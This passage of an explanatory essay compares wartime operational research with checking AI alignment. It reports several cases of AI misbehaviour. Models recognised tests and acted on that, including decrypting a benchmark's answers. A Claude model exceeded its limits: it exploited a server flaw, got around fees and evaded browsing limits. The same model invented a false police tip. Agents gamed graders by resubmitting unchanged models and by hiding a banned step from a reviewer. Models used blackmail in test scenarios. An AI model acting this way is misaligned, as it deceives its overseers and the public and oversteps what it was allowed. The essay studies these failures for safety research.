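The stronger objection is that companies control evaluators' access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for the next study has a reason to soften criticism in the current one. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, which suggests that this pressure has not silenced it, but outsiders cannot know what it might have written with a legal right to return. Independence alone would not be enough.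 Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

In-house researchers face more direct pressure because their employer earns money by releasing models. Cotra observes that employees stand to gain far more from speed than outside scientists do. Their safety work can also improve the product. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop training from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly, and the method later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Goodfire's help with debugging could similarly make OpenAI's training more efficient as well as safer.

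Safety research still has value despite this overlap, because a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful. But the overlap means a company will tend to fund safety work that also improves its products, and work that can only slow a release will have less internal support.

### The developer makes the hazard

Coastal Command's scientists were fighting a threat that the enemy had built. When they found that depth charges were exploding too deep, the news embarrassed some officers, but everyone at headquarters wanted the charges to sink submarines, and correcting the fault harmed only the enemy. When an AI developer discovers dangerous behaviour, the problem is in its own product, and correcting it may mean delaying a release while competitors carry on.

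An in-house safety team may find it easier to ask how to release a model safely than whether to train it, much as Bomber Command's operational research section did not question the choice of targets. METR's position at Anthropic is somewhat like that of the army scientists who checked the air force's claims in Normandy, except that METR needs Anthropic's permission to investigate, while the army could search the battlefield without the air force's permission.

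The aims conflict only in part. A company's leaders and staff would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, and both companies have accepted some delay for safety. But a developer that slows down alone bears the full commercial cost, while the reduction in risk benefits everyone and may be small if its rivals keep going. According to White's letter, Amodei has now proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Such a law would bind competitors too, so a safety team could ask for more time without asking its employer to fall behind.

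## How results can be checked in radar, anti-submarine war and AI alignment

A legal speed limit on AI development would give safety teams more time, but time helps only if they can find out whether their fixes work. Wartime scientists varied widely in how quickly they could check their work. The Rad Lab's gun-radar team learned from one flight and a roll of film whether its radar set pointed at the aircraft. Coastal Command's scientists sometimes waited months for enough attacks on U-boats to compare two methods. The scientists who argued over bombing German cities got no reliable answer about civilian morale until after the war.

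How much researchers learn depends on how soon a result appears, whether anyone can check it independently, how often the event occurs and whether the subject of the study reacts.

| Work | When a result appears | Independent check | How often it occurs | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming a gun by radar, 1941 | Within days | Photographs from the turret | Every test flight | None in trials |
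| Depth-charge attacks | Days to months | Photographs, for about a quarter of attacks in mid-1943 | About one attack in 500 flying hours | U-boats changed tactics and equipment within months |
| Bombing to break morale | After the war | Post-war survey | One campaign | Defences and industry adapted |
| Reducing a known fault in an AI model | Within hours | Benchmarks, which are only proxies | Over a hundred trials in two days | The model may learn the test |
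| Unintended actions on real systems | Weeks to months | Logs, if someone searches them | Rarely | The model may act differently in tests |
| Catastrophe from a misaligned model | Possibly too late to respond | None in advance | Never so far | The model might hide the fault |

The wartime results look easier to check now than they did then. Pilots' claims of destroyed tanks proved far too high once investigators counted the wrecks, but the services had to send someone to count them and often relied on the claims instead. AI researchers can similarly investigate faults that have already appeared, but they have no physical evidence to examine for a catastrophe that has not happened.

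### The cost of waiting for sinkings

E. J. Williams predicted that a shallower depth setting would raise kills from 1 or 2 per cent of attacks to between 10 and 20 per cent. Suppose Coastal Command had wanted to confirm a rise from 2 to 10 per cent by having half its crews use each setting. The number of attacks it needed at each setting is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.02)²

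The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between two equally good settings to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The second bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance. The trial needs about 135 attacks at each setting, or 270 in all, which is more than the 215 Williams had for his whole study. At one attack in 500 hours, the crews would have had to fly 135,000 hours.

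The trial would also have let about 11 U-boats escape, because the better setting would have sunk about 14 and the worse one about three. A smaller improvement takes far longer to confirm, because telling a sinking rate of 2 per cent from one of 4 per cent requires about 1,140 attacks at each setting. Coastal Command made only 1,170 Torpex attacks in the entire war.

This is why the scientists relied so much on geometry and photographs. A photograph shows how far the charges missed, while a count of sinkings shows only whether each attack sank the submarine, and few did. If sticks of charges scatter by about 70 yards around their average position, a dozen photographs are enough to detect that the average is 60 yards too far ahead. Since only a quarter of attacks produced usable photographs, collecting a dozen would take about 50 attacks.

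The shortcut worked because the scientists knew roughly how close a charge had to explode to sink a U-boat. Alignment researchers also have many intermediate measures, such as scores on deception tests, but nobody knows how much a better score today reduces the chance of serious deception by a much more capable model.

### Ten thousand clean runs

AI developers can run many more trials than Coastal Command could. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without a serious failure. If the runs are independent and the model fails with probability *p* in each, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so at 95 per cent confidence the tests rule out only higher failure rates. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about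 three million runs without a failure.

A test of this size could easily miss rare incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access. If each case occupied a single transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have missed all three about four times in five.

The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use. A safety evaluation presents a model with situations and measures how likely it is to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. If the builders left out the situation in which the model fails, even ten million runs without a failure would put no upper bound on the rate of that failure.

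### Models that recognise a test

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and sometimes act on that knowledge. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-search test, and decrypted the answers.

Anthropic now tries to measure whether its models recognise tests and act differently because of them. Its automated audits put a model through simulated situations. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier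 models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company has done little to estimate whether the model behaved better or worse in those cases, or by how much.

The size of the problem depends on which tests the model recognises. If a tester discarded a random 43 per cent of 10,000 clean runs, the remaining 5,700 would still put an upper bound of about 5 in 10,000 on the failure rate. But a model probably finds it easier to recognise dramatic situations, such as a chance to sabotage its successor, which are where a serious failure would occur. If it recognised all of them, the other runs would provide no evidence about sabotage.

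A model's belief that it is being tested does not explain all misbehaviour. In its study of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one case to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that the systems were real. The model recognised that real damage was more likely and attacked anyway. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

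U-boat crews also reacted to the people studying them, by fitting receivers that detected the aircraft's radar. Coastal Command's sightings per hour then fell, so the scientists could tell that something had changed. If an AI model behaved better whenever it recognised a test, its scores would rise instead, and its developers might take this for progress. Training that rewards good behaviour in recognisable tests could produce this effect without any intent to deceive.

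### Ten faults that AI agents could reduce

Some alignment problems give quick and repeatable feedback. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten that already had public benchmarks, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). AI agents tried to reduce these faults in small models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

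Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero.

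Coastal Command never had a way to test ideas like this. The agents used the untrained model as a control, and they could test a bad idea without harm, whereas a bad idea tested at Coastal Command could let a U-boat escape.

On all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on another problem with a single numerical score, nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers.

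Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

The comparison was set up in a way that favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Testing on an unseen benchmark gives some protection, since luck on one test should not carry over to another. The agents' advantage in speed and cost is much harder to dispute. An agent cost about $4 an hour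 to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65 per cent in a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that benchmarks and audits are proxies for behaviour in use. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they point out that agents cannot optimise against a failure that nobody has defined. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and each attempt to correct one would then take far longer than half an hour.

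### Problems with only expert opinion as a check

Choosing which safety research to pursue has no benchmark of this kind. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could at least match experienced researchers' choices between two proposals. They first had to find proposals on which the researchers agreed. Researchers scored proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Their estimated agreement before discussion was 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. It reached 68 per cent for choices that researchers still felt strongly about afterwards, and 77 per cent once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

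The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60 per cent of the remaining 92 pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. If those 74 belong to the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers its question when they compare two answers to the same question. Future models may correct this, but a more basic limit is that the test measures agreement with experts and excludes most of the cases on which they disagree. A model that learned to match the experts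 would reproduce any mistaken view they share of which research matters.

One way to test whether a model can judge research is to plant errors in it. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, reconstructed experiment designs from published papers and paired each with a copy containing one deliberate flaw. A human check suggested that about 86 per cent of the 1,858 pairs were valid. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder design 77.9 per cent of the time. The choices of the models tested depended heavily on which design came first, and they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. A developer who relied on such a model to review research would catch many errors, but would be most likely to miss those in proposals that looked respectable.

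### What the police tip revealed

Benchmarks contain only the situations that their designers thought of. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what Claude models did when they could act on real systems. They ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around requirements for tokens or fees to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

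Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. On a sensitive Philadelphia police form, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description.

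The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it ten weeks later, on 28 September. An AI company can release another model in that time. Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had known nothing about it. They then found the entry in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Both organisations had the records needed to check what had happened the whole time, but neither had a reason to look.

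The incident happened during an internal exercise, so developers cannot count on catching such behaviour before it reaches the outside world. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked all the known cases in its tests. That is a necessary step, but the tools could be tested only on cases that someone had already found. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI who now works at Transluce, told TechCrunch that the disclosure was encouraging but showed the need for independent verification.

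### When the first failure comes too late

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) is an early statement of the argument that alignment cannot rely on trial and error. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. Wentworth reasons that if this works for AI, people will probably correct the faults in time, so the deadliest cases are those in which it fails, and researchers should concentrate on them. Trial and error could fail if AI abilities jumped so suddenly that the first powerful system had to be right, or if a model behaved well in order to deceive the people checking it.

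Wentworth thinks more ordinary causes are also more dependable. Suppose a software company pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and the customers' problems continue without the manager seeing them. He argues that training from human feedback has a similar effect, because it rewards a model for faults that people overlook. Other faults take too long to appear. A laboratory test of leaded petrol would have needed to run for decades at large scale to reveal the harm.

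The usual reply is that smaller failures come first and give warning. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, and argued that developers could use the cases to measure similar failures and build safeguards. It had earlier found models using blackmail in invented scenarios, and has since reported substantial progress on those tests. The police tip also fits this pattern, since a harmless failure led the company to disconnect its evaluations from the internet.

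The reply is convincing for faults that grow gradually and leave a record. It is weaker when the worst cases leave no witnesses. Bomber Command's scientists learned of the Germans' upward-firing guns too late, probably in part because few crews who met them came home to describe the attack. The reply also gets weaker as models become more capable, because METR's October reassurance rested mainly on the models' limited abilities. A good test result after a fix may mean that the fault is gone, or that training has taught the model to avoid showing it in that test, and repeating the test cannot show which is true.

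Researchers can sometimes create feedback where there was none, as Ebadian and colleagues did by planting flaws. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's faults from what researchers knew about the previous one. Researchers could use past generations to measure how often such forecasts were right, but not to establish whether a forecast would hold for a model unlike any before it.

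Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. In an older passage that Wentworth quotes, he explains why trial and error might make this worse. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time, such as reducing reported crime, but reported crime can fall without any crime being prevented. The RAF's practice of judging squadrons by the share of aircraft ready to fly had the same weakness.

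Current models show signs of such gaming. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. That is one commentator's impression, but Chen and colleagues counted cases of cheating and found them in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or hid a banned step from the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, through a lucky resubmission.

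Chen and colleagues caught these attempts with a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning, where some agents had stated their plans openly. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. The 2.4 per cent figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.
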